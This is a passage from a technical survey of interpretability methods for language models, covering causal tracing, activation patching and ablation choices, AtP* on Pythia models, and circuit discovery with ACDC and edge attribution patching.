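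Hase and colleagues argued that locating a fact and editing it are different questions, and did not conclude that the traces were wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing tests where a change of weights can alter the answer. These places can differ because the residual stream is a sum. If five layers each add 1 unit in favour of "Seattle", an edit that makes another layer add 6 units in favour of "Paris" may outweigh them, provided the components that use the sum come later. Hase and colleagues also credited tracing with a useful finding at a coarser level, that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens.

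The inference also fails in the opposite direction, from successful editing to localization. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this for truthfulness rather than facts in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They selected 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads, using classifiers that predict from a head's activations whether an answer is true. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough for a similar result. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour belongs to the edited place, so ROME's success doesn't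 validate the traces, which have to be judged as measurements in their own right.

### Noise or another subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing experiment with different settings. They compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with another subject of the same kind and number of tokens, as in the pair "Chromebook Pixel is developed by" and "Wii MotionPlus is developed by". They built 145 such pairs and patched five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The effects had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a swapped subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

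Swapping the subject preserves whatever the two subjects share, such as being a consumer device, while adding noise damages that information as well. Some of the gap between the two methods' results may therefore reflect the broader range of information that noise tests, rather than an error.

But noise also puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in the indirect object identification task. On clean sentences, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names left this pattern intact, with the roles of the two names reversed. Adding noise to the repeated name made the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only 49 percent of it after noise. A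 component can thus work correctly in the restoration run but show little effect, because the noise has disrupted the heads that depend on it.

The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings caused too little damage to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly below the original setting.

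When Zhang and Nanda traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Noise therefore does not always exaggerate the peak, and no simple correction can convert one kind of result into the other.

### Probability or logit difference, one layer or ten

Zhang and Nanda also compared metrics. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided the total by the corresponding total for the middle subject tokens:

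| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With probability as the metric, the last subject token dominates under either corruption method. With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the middle tokens have the larger total, so a researcher using these settings might never have singled out the last subject token.

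Measuring effects in probability tends to sharpen peaks because probability rises steeply once the right answer's logit gets close to the top competing logit. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one is 4 logits behind in the corrupted run, which gives it a probability of 1.8 percent. A patch that raises the logit difference by 2 brings this to 11.9 percent, and a patch that raises it by 4 brings it to 50 percent. The second patch has twice the effect on the logit difference but almost five times the effect on the probability.

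Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. On the indirect object task, swapping names left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03, and the metric missed head 11.10, a negative name mover. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, detected the head.

The third choice is how many neighbouring layers to restore together. If the layers acted independently, restoring a window of several would recover the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 XL, with noise and probability as in the original experiment, the peaks for windows of three, five and ten MLP layers were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peaks of the summed effects. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from passing between its layers,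 and several layers may together push an answer past a threshold that none of them reaches alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers. A result from restoring ten layers measures their joint effect and is not evidence that the middle layer matters on its own.

### What newer models show

Later work has found the early MLP site in many models, but not all. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models, using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric. GPT and LLaMA models had large effects in early MLPs at the last subject token. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the large effects were in early attention layers instead.

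For the Qwen-based models, a second test gave a different result from the first. Choe and colleagues restored the stream but held those attention layers at their corrupted outputs, and the effect hardly fell. They concluded that this test does not suppress attention enough, so they set the layers' outputs to zero, which again pointed to attention. But the first two results are compatible if attention and some other route can each deliver the fact, as in the OR circuit described earlier. Zeroing five layers at once is also drastic, for reasons that apply to zero ablation in general.

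*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extended the method to models that fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It traced two of these models and two ordinary language models, and found the same two sites in all four: MLPs at the last subject token and attention at the position of the answer. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) covers models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. It also changes the metric, scoring a restoration by the logit difference between the true answer and a false one.

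### When zero and mean ablation disagree

Ablation results similarly depend on the choice of replacement value. In a 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, zero and mean ablation gave very different results. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. One feature in layer 12 responded when a token occurred for the second time. Across 2,000 test sequences, setting head 3 of that layer to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent, while setting the head to its average output raised it by 7 percent. Zero ablation suggests that one head drives the feature, but under mean ablation no head in the layer changed the feature's activation by more than about 14 percent.

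The average activation is not enough to establish that mean ablation gives the correct estimate and that the zero-ablation result is an artefact. Suppose the head adds between 7 and 13 units to the feature, and 10 on average. Zeroing the head removes 10 units on average. Replacing its output with the mean removes nothing on average, because gains on some sequences cancel losses on others, even though the head's variation may carry useful information. The average was also taken over the test sequences, which all contained a repeated token, so it preserves any constant signal that a token has repeated. An average over sequences without repeats would be a better test. The result does show that zero ablation alone is not enough evidence to credit the head.

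In the same experiment, however, another feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30 percent under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed a way to choose the replacement on principle. They ask how well the model could perform on a task without any information from the component about the particular input. The replacement must then be independent of the input, and among all such replacements they take the constant that does the least damage:

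$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\Big[L\big(F(X \mid \text{do}(o_c \leftarrow a)),\, F(X)\big)\Big].$$

Here $F(X)$ is the model's output on input $X$, and $L$ measures how much the replacement changes the output. The researchers start the constant at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than optimal ablation, which uses the best constant. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can do no less damage than the best one. Resampling draws a value at random, and the average damage over many values cannot be lower than the damage from the best value. All of these methods delete the same information about the input, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation comes from the misleading information that Li and Janson call spoofing.

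The excess is large on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation, but 89 percent as much as patching from a sentence with different names. It also ranked components much as this patching did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These results support using matched prompts as the reference where suitable ones exist.

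Li and Janson then repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They trained the constant on 60 percent of the facts and tested it on the rest. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2 percent. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7 percent on average, compared with 7.0 percent under noise. Some single layers now stood out too, with attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovering more than 8 percent. The important layers were therefore easier to distinguish from the unimportant ones without wide windows. However, the training objective favours constants that let the restored component recover the answer, so the training itself may raise the peaks.

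Optimal ablation has other limits. Like the mean, the constant can preserve whatever is the same on every input in the set. If every possible value of a component carries specific information, even the best constant will give later layers false information. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small show that models can have substantial redundancy. Training the constants also makes the method too slow for a quick check on thousands of components.

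### What an estimate can be compared with

Once a researcher has chosen the prompts, the corruption, the direction of patching, the metric and which activations to replace, the patching effect is an exact number. It can therefore serve as the ground truth for measuring an estimate's error. But it is not a general measure of a component's importance, because a different corruption or metric gives a different, equally exact number.

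A fair comparison therefore has to use the same settings for both methods. If a gradient score for the logit difference on swapped subjects disagrees with a causal trace that uses noise and probability, the gradient may still be accurate. Meng and colleagues reported that integrated gradients did not reveal the large-scale pattern in their traces, but they showed this with maps and did not measure the error. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, however, multiplying activations by gradients picked out the same token and layers as tracing. Neither result shows how accurately a gradient would predict an individual patching effect.

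An estimate that matches patching perfectly also reproduces any distortion in the patching. Repeating the patching with other settings can expose such distortion, and Zhang and Nanda did this on two further tasks. When GPT-2 Small had to complete a year so that it was later than one given earlier, patching identified mostly different heads with noise than with token replacement. When a four-layer model had to complete the documentation of a Python function, patching identified heads 3.0 and 3.6 under both corruptions and all three metrics. Earlier work had already identified these as the heads that move the answer into place.

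## A systematic search for missed components in Pythia

Finding the components that attribution patching misses requires running activation patching on every component under the same settings. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this on four language models and used the results to compare attribution patching with other fast methods. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives. The team also traced the method's worst misses to two causes and proposed a corrected version, AtP\*, that addresses both.

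### The models, the prompts and the cost measure

The models were the 410-million, 1-billion, 2.8-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The components were the query, key, value and output of every attention head in one set of experiments, and individual MLP neurons in another. Each component counted separately at every token position. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 20,480 neurons, so even a seven-token prompt has about 5 million places to patch.

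| Setting | Clean prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital to country | "City: Barcelona, Country:" → Spain | Beijing instead of Barcelona | Neurons |
| Indirect object | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" → Jessica | Ashley instead of the second Michael | Attention |
| Random text | A passage from a training corpus | An unrelated passage | Both |
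| Indirect object, 120 pairs | All assignments of six names | A third name as the giver | Attention |
| "a" or "an", 100 pairs | A request for an object such as a boat | An object such as an apple | Neurons |

In the indirect object pairs, the corrupted prompt has no single right answer, because Ashley could give the drink to either Michael or Jessica. A logit difference would depend on which of the two the researcher picked, so Kramár and colleagues measured the log probability of the clean answer instead. Log probability, unlike the logit difference, isn't linear in the final logits, which makes the test slightly harder for a linear estimate.

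Kramár and colleagues judged each method by the number of forward passes it took to find the $K$ components with the largest patching effects. Each method first ranks the components. The researcher then patches them one at a time in that order, a step the paper calls verification. The total is the number of passes used for the ranking plus the number of patches made until all $K$ are found. A perfect ranking would need exactly $K$ patches.

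Under this measure, a single false negative can add a lot of compute. In GPT-2 Small, a search for the top seven heads would take at least 27 patches, because attribution patching ranks one of them, head 4.11, 27th. In a search over 5 million neurons, a similar mistake could add thousands of passes.

### Saturated attention

An attention head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones. Each comparison gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score is far above the rest, its weight is almost 1, and a small change in the score hardly changes the weight. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even if the patch would change the score enough to shift the head's attention to another position.

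Suppose a head attends to two positions, and let $x$ be the first position's score minus the second's. The head's weight on the first position is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which has slope $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$. In the clean run $x$ is 8, and patching the query changes it to $-2$.

| | Calculation | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change | $\sigma(-2) - \sigma(8) = 0.1192 - 0.9997$ | −0.8805 |
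| Linear estimate at the clean value | $-10 \times 0.000335$ | −0.0034 |

If moving all the attention from the second position to the first adds 3 to the metric, the patching effect is −2.64 but the estimate is −0.01, so the head would end up far down the ranking. Starting from the corrupted run gives a different error. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimate predicts that the weight will rise by 1.05, which is impossible because the weight starts at 0.12 and cannot exceed 1.

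Kramár and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia-12B. On the pair about Barcelona and Beijing, many of the attention components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a lot.

Their correction computes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. If $\alpha$ is the vector of attention weights for one query, the new estimate is

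$$\hat\Delta = \big(\alpha_{\text{patched}} - \alpha_{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot\nabla_\alpha M(\alpha_{\text{clean}}).$$

In the example, the weight changes by −0.8805 and the gradient is 3, so the estimate is their product, −2.64. This matches the patching effect exactly because the metric is linear in the attention weights. In a real model, nonlinear steps follow the attention weights, but the estimate still treats them as linear. This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's later argument that local fixes of this kind are structurally incomplete.

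For a query, one computes the attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, which takes about as much computation as the model's ordinary attention step. A key takes more computation because it affects the weights of every later query. Recomputing all of those weights separately for each key takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt's length.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using a property of the softmax. Patching one key changes one score per query, and the weights on all the other positions keep their proportions. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and patching the first key lowers its weight to 0.2. The other two then sum to 0.8 in the ratio 3 to 2, so they become 0.48 and 0.32. With this shortcut, the computation grows only with the square of the sequence length, and correcting every query and key takes less computation than two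 forward passes. Value vectors and head outputs don't need the correction, because they enter the calculation after the softmax.

An attention score can have a gradient of zero for another reason, which Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, described. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weight $\alpha_k$, the gradient with respect to the score $s_j$ is

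$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Saturation makes this small because one weight is near 1 and the others are near 0. It is also small if the positions that receive attention carry the same information, since $g_j - g_k$ is then zero. In one of their examples, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at the three positions are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the attention to the other position, so the head's output stays at 1 unless both are removed.

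Recomputing the softmax doesn't help here. The patching effect of each score is zero, so the estimate of zero agrees with activation patching. The two scores form an OR circuit, which noising one score at a time cannot detect.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers often have opposite signs. If they are nearly equal in size, a modest error in estimating one of them can reduce the estimated total effect, which is their sum, to near zero.

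Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of −3.0 and an indirect effect of +2.7, for a total effect of −0.3. The indirect effect passes through nonlinear steps, and the gradient overestimates it by 10 percent, at +2.97. The estimated total is then −0.03, a tenth of the true value. An 11 percent overestimate would bring it almost to zero.

How vulnerable a component is depends on the ratio of its direct effect to its total effect, which is 10 in this example. Kramár and colleagues computed this ratio for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had underrated most and that their correction recovered. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means an error of 9 percent in estimating the indirect effect is enough to bring the estimated total to zero.

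The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between different indirect routes. Three neurons are not much evidence for the explanation, though the correction's success adds some support.

### GradDrop

The correction for cancellation is GradDrop. It computes the gradient once for each layer of the model, each time blocking the routes that pass through that layer. In practice this means setting the gradient to zero at the layer's output, which has the same effect as holding that output at its clean value. If the blocked layer carried one of two cancelling effects, the other now shows up in full. With $L$ layers, and with $\delta = a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}}$, the score for one prompt pair is

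$$\hat c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\,\delta\cdot\nabla_a M^{(\ell)}\big|,$$

where $M^{(\ell)}$ is the metric with layer $\ell$ blocked. The absolute values stop estimates of opposite sign from cancelling in the average. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the neuron from the example is in a model with 36 layers, and its whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, with an absolute value of 3.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 leaves the estimate at 0.03. The score is

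$$\frac{3.0 + 34 \times 0.03}{35} \approx 0.115.$$

This is nearly four times the original estimate, but still well below the true effect of 0.3. GradDrop therefore moves the neuron up the ranking, which is enough if patching is then used to measure the effect.

The score also cannot fall far below the original estimate for most components. If a component's indirect effect depends on only five of the 36 layers, blocking any of the remaining 30 leaves the estimate unchanged, so the score is at least 30/35 of the original. The score can be far above the original only if effects along different routes strongly cancel. Kramár and colleagues treat these arguments as intuitions and rely on their experiments for evidence. In those experiments, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it the same.

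GradDrop takes $L$ extra backward passes, or the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B that is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much computation as 37 forward passes. This amount does not depend on the number of components, so it is trivial next to patching each of 5 million neurons. But if a researcher only wants the top ten components, GradDrop could take more computation than patching them.

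AtP\* is attribution patching with both changes, the exact softmax and GradDrop.

### How the alternatives compared

The simplest alternative is to patch components in random order. Finding all of the top ten among 5 million neurons this way takes about 4.7 million passes on average, because the last of the ten tends to come near the end.

The other methods patch many components together. They rely on the assumption that the effect of patching a set is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each component alone.

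- **Blocks.** The researcher divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group, and then searches the groups with the largest effects one component at a time. Kramár and colleagues tried group sizes from 2 to 250. Even with 250 neurons per group, 5 million neurons need about 20,000 passes before the search inside the groups can begin.
- **Hierarchical search.** Groups contain smaller groups, and the researcher follows the large effects downwards. If only one neuron mattered, splitting each group into three would find it among 5 million in about 42 passes. With many neurons of either sign, a group's effects can cancel and hide a large one.
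- **Subsampling.** The researcher patches random subsets that include each component with a probability of 1 or 3 percent. A component's estimated effect is the average result of the subsets that contain it, minus the average of those that do not. Every pass provides some information about every component, but in a subset of 50,000 neurons, one neuron's contribution is hard to tell from the variation in the others.

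All of these needed fewer passes than patching in random order, and attribution patching significantly outperformed them all. It produces a ranking with very little compute, and it estimates each component separately, so other components' effects add no noise. AtP\* did better still. In the case that Kramár and colleagues show in detail, most of the gain for attention components came from recomputing the softmax.

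When each method had to find only 90 percent of the top components, AtP\*'s few remaining misses no longer counted against it. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated passages, so it does not seem to need a carefully matched pair or a sharply defined circuit.

GradDrop mattered less on the sets of 100 and 120 pairs. Whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompts, so a component missed on one pair will usually show up on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

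On the 120 indirect object pairs, AtP\* performed notably worse when the true effects were measured by denoising instead of noising, and this remains unexplained. It is a reason to be more cautious about relying on AtP\*'s ranking when denoising.

Zhang and colleagues later found almost no benefit from AtP\* when the goal was different. They ranked the 14,336 neurons of a layer in Gemma-2-9B, patched the top-ranked ones, and kept the gradient estimates for the rest. They then added up the errors over all neurons and divided by the total size of the true effects. With AtP\*, they patched 256 neurons per layer.

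| Task | Plain ranking, then patching | AtP\* ranking, then patching |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.292% in 2.61 s | 1.286% in 3.46 s |
| Factual completion | 1.725% in 1.29 s | 1.721% in 2.69 s |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% in 1.67 s | 0.898% in 2.62 s |

This is consistent with the Pythia results. The Pythia components were all neurons, so the softmax correction did not apply and only GradDrop could change the scores. Most of the error also came from thousands of unpatched neurons with small effects, and changing which few hundred neurons to patch hardly affects that error. Kramár and colleagues built AtP\* to find large effects that a ranking would otherwise miss, and did not assess how closely its scores match the true effect sizes.

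Their evidence covers one model family and few prompts, because each setting needed its own exhaustive sweep. They studied only small components, and they are less sure that attribution patching works for whole layers or groups of layers. In those cases they suggest ordinary activation patching, or Blocks and subsampling if there are too many places to patch.

They also left out Nanda's suggestion of treating the normalisation scale as a constant. They showed in a toy model with only normalisation that this helps when the clean and corrupted vectors are of similar length, or when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees. It is mostly worse than the standard gradient when the vectors are close together, as they usually are after a patch to a single head or neuron.

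### Patching the top of the ranking

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only as a filter before activation patching, so false positives mattered little to them and they did not measure how common these were.

Verification works well for finding the most important components. In the Gemma experiments, patching the neurons with the largest estimates recovered nearly all of the true top ten. But verification improves the overall accuracy of the scores only slightly. It lowered the total error from 1.828 to 1.725 percent on the factual task, and from 1.474 to 1.292 percent on the indirect object task.

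It is harder to decide how far down the ranking to go. Even if the last hundred components patched all had tiny effects, the next one could still be a false negative with a large effect.

### Bounding what remains

Kramár and colleagues therefore proposed a statistical test of the components below the cut-off. It reuses subsampling, and in their experiments it covered everything outside the top 1,024:

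1. Patch many random subsets of components and record the change in the metric each time.
2. For each component below the cut-off, take the average change in the subsets that contain it, $\bar\imath_+$, and in those that do not, $\bar\imath_-$. The difference estimates the component's effect.
3. Choose a threshold $\theta$ and test whether the data rule out an effect of that size or larger.
4. Find the smallest $\theta$ that the data rule out for every component below the cut-off.

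A conventional test assumes that there is no effect and looks for evidence against that. Here the starting assumption is that the component does have an effect of at least $\theta$, and the data have to show otherwise. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar\imath_+ - \bar\imath_-|}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. Suppose a component's estimated effect is 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010. With many samples, ruling out an effect of $\theta$ at 99 percent confidence requires $t$ to be at least 2.33, so the smallest threshold is 0.043. Four times as many subsets would halve the standard error and bring the threshold down to 0.032, if the estimate stayed the same.

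The final bound is the highest of these thresholds among all the remaining components. It doesn't need the correction usually made when testing millions of components at once, some of which will look important by chance. The bound is wrong only if the test wrongly rules out a large effect for the component that has it, and the chance of that is at most 1 percent. Chance results among the other components can only raise the bound, so it starts out loose and may take many subsets to become useful.

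In one case, AtP\* had missed a component with a fairly large effect, and the bound fell to about the size of that effect reasonably early. In another, AtP\* had missed no component with a large effect, and the bound kept falling as the number of subsets grew.

The subsampling test is most worthwhile when there are many prompt pairs. Verifying 1,024 components on 100 pairs takes 102,400 patches. Subsampling can draw a different pair for each subset, so the number of patches does not multiply with the number of pairs. Kramár and colleagues found that it took substantially less compute than verification.

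A bound of 0.05 at 99 percent confidence means that, if its assumptions hold, no single component below the cut-off is likely to have a patching effect above 0.05 under the chosen prompts and metric. It does not identify the largest remaining component or show how many others come close to the limit, so there could still be a thousand components with effects of 0.04.

The test assumes that the results of patching subsets are roughly normally distributed and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold. For anyone willing to use more compute, they suggest a bootstrap test that does not need the assumption.

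Interactions between components are a more serious difficulty. If each subset includes a component with probability $p$, and components interact only in pairs, the expected estimate is

$$\text{true effect} + p \times \text{sum of the component's interactions with all others}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and interactions that add up to −30, a component with an effect of 0.3 would appear to have none. An average interaction of −0.000006 across 5 million neurons would produce that total. More subsets would reduce the random error but not this bias. A smaller $p$ would reduce the bias, but each component would appear in fewer subsets.

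The bound applies to a component's average effect over a set of prompts, which can be small even if the component is decisive for a few of them. Kramár and colleagues, for example, saw a few components that responded only to one particular name. The bound also covers only individual components, so two heads that can each substitute for the other can both fall below any threshold even though at least one of them is necessary.

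## Finding circuits by scoring the connections between components

A component's patching effect shows how much the model's output depends on it, but not which later components use its output. To find a whole circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final logits. An edge runs from one node to another when the first node's output is part of the second node's input. A model has far more edges than components, so patching each edge exactly takes much longer, and researchers rely more on estimates.

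### Patching one edge

A node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. Patching the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ changes only the part of that sum that comes from $u$:

$$\Delta_{u\to v} = M\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(h_v \leftarrow h_v + o_u(x_{\text{corr}}) - o_u(x_{\text{clean}}))\big) - M(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $h_v$ is the input of $v$. All other nodes still receive the clean output of $u$. Patching the component $u$ itself would change what every later node receives.

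Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. These edges run from 157 senders (the embedding, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs) to 445 receivers (the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, the 12 MLPs and the logits). The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and GPT-2 XL has more than 2.2 million edges.

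Scoring edges can also reveal effects that cancel. By the chain rule, the gradient at a component's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs that receive it. A component's attribution patching score is therefore the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If one edge scores −3.0 and another +2.97, the component scores −0.03 and looks unimportant, but both edges rank near the top. Scoring edges doesn't reveal effects that cancel only after the receiving node.

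### Automated circuit discovery

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done for indirect object identification:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ and choose a threshold $\tau$.
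2. Go through the nodes from the logits back to the embedding. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Replace the edge's contribution with its value on the corrupted prompt and run the model.
4. If the output moves further from the full model's output by less than $\tau$, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

The edges that are still clean at the end form the circuit. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. If $H$ is the graph that remains and $H'$ is the same graph without the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge when

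$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

ACDC tests each edge in a model that earlier removals have already altered. If two edges are backups for each other, patching either one alone in a clean model has no effect. ACDC removes whichever it tests first, but the other then becomes necessary and stays, so the order of testing determines which edge ends up in the circuit. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected the result.

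In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all 68. ACDC also recovered all five component types in the known circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. ACDC did poorly on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, but recovered their circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros. On indirect object identification, it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference. These heads work against the right answer, so removing them raises the logit difference, and a rule that penalises only decreases removes them. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

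### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with a gradient estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP):

$$\hat\Delta_{u\to v} = \big(o_u(x_{\text{corr}}) - o_u(x_{\text{clean}})\big)\cdot \nabla_{h_v} M(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

EAP takes the difference at the sender and the gradient at the receiver. In GPT-2 Small, two forward passes give the 157 differences and one backward pass gives the 445 gradients. Each edge's score is then the dot product of two stored vectors. EAP averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by the absolute value of their average score and keeps the top $k$.

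EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric. In the clean run, the divergence between the model and itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with known circuits, which were indirect object identification, Greater-Than, and completing the documentation for a Python function. For each method, it varied the cut-off and plotted the share of the circuit's edges the method found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. EAP had the largest area on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third.

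On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues also compared EAP's estimates with the exact effects of patching the same edges. The estimates were poor, with a straight-line fit accounting for 27 percent of the variance ($R^2 = 0.27$). The slope was 0.531, and they concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope of 0.531 suggests that an edge with a large estimate tends to have a true effect smaller than the estimate, as one would expect from noisy scores. It does not show that the estimates are generally too large, because a weak correlation also flattens a fitted line. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is $0.531/0.52 = 1.02$, and the estimates and the true effects vary by about the same amount. For the most extreme edges,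 Syed and colleagues showed overestimation directly. As they moved an edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean value overstated the change.

### How poor estimates can still recover a circuit

Recovering a circuit requires only that its edges rank above the others. Take four edges, of which A and B belong to the circuit:

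| Edge | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The estimate for A is less than half its true effect, the estimate for B is four times too large, and $R^2$ is only 0.08. But A and B have the two highest estimates, so keeping the top two recovers the circuit perfectly. The result was similar on indirect object identification, where only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25.

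Besides measuring effects exactly, ACDC differs from EAP in the conditions under which it tests edges. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting one edge in an otherwise clean model, while ACDC tests edges in a model that is already partly corrupted. An exact method can therefore perform worse than an approximate one because of its search procedure, even if every measurement is correct. For instance, when the metric is the logit difference, ACDC drops edges that work against the right answer. EAP can rank these edges highly because it uses absolute values, and the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification includes such edges.

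The reference circuits used for comparison may contain errors. Conmy and colleagues warn that people who trace circuits by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Their reference circuit for indirect object identification has 1,041 edges, too many for anyone to have confirmed the role of each.

Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then ACDC on the edges that EAP keeps. On the documentation task, this gave better results than EAP alone.

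### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit can also be tested without a reference circuit, by checking how well it performs when everything else is corrupted. Its faithfulness is

$$F(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M(G)$ is the full model's metric on the clean prompt, $M(\varnothing)$ is the metric with every edge corrupted, and $M(C)$ is the metric with only the circuit's edges intact. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the corrupted model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model.

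To compute $M(C)$, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives each node $v$ the input

$$h_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} o_u + \sum_{(u,v)\notin C} o_u(x_{\text{corr}}).$$

The output $o_u$ in the first sum comes from the current run, so it may already contain corrupted information from earlier nodes.

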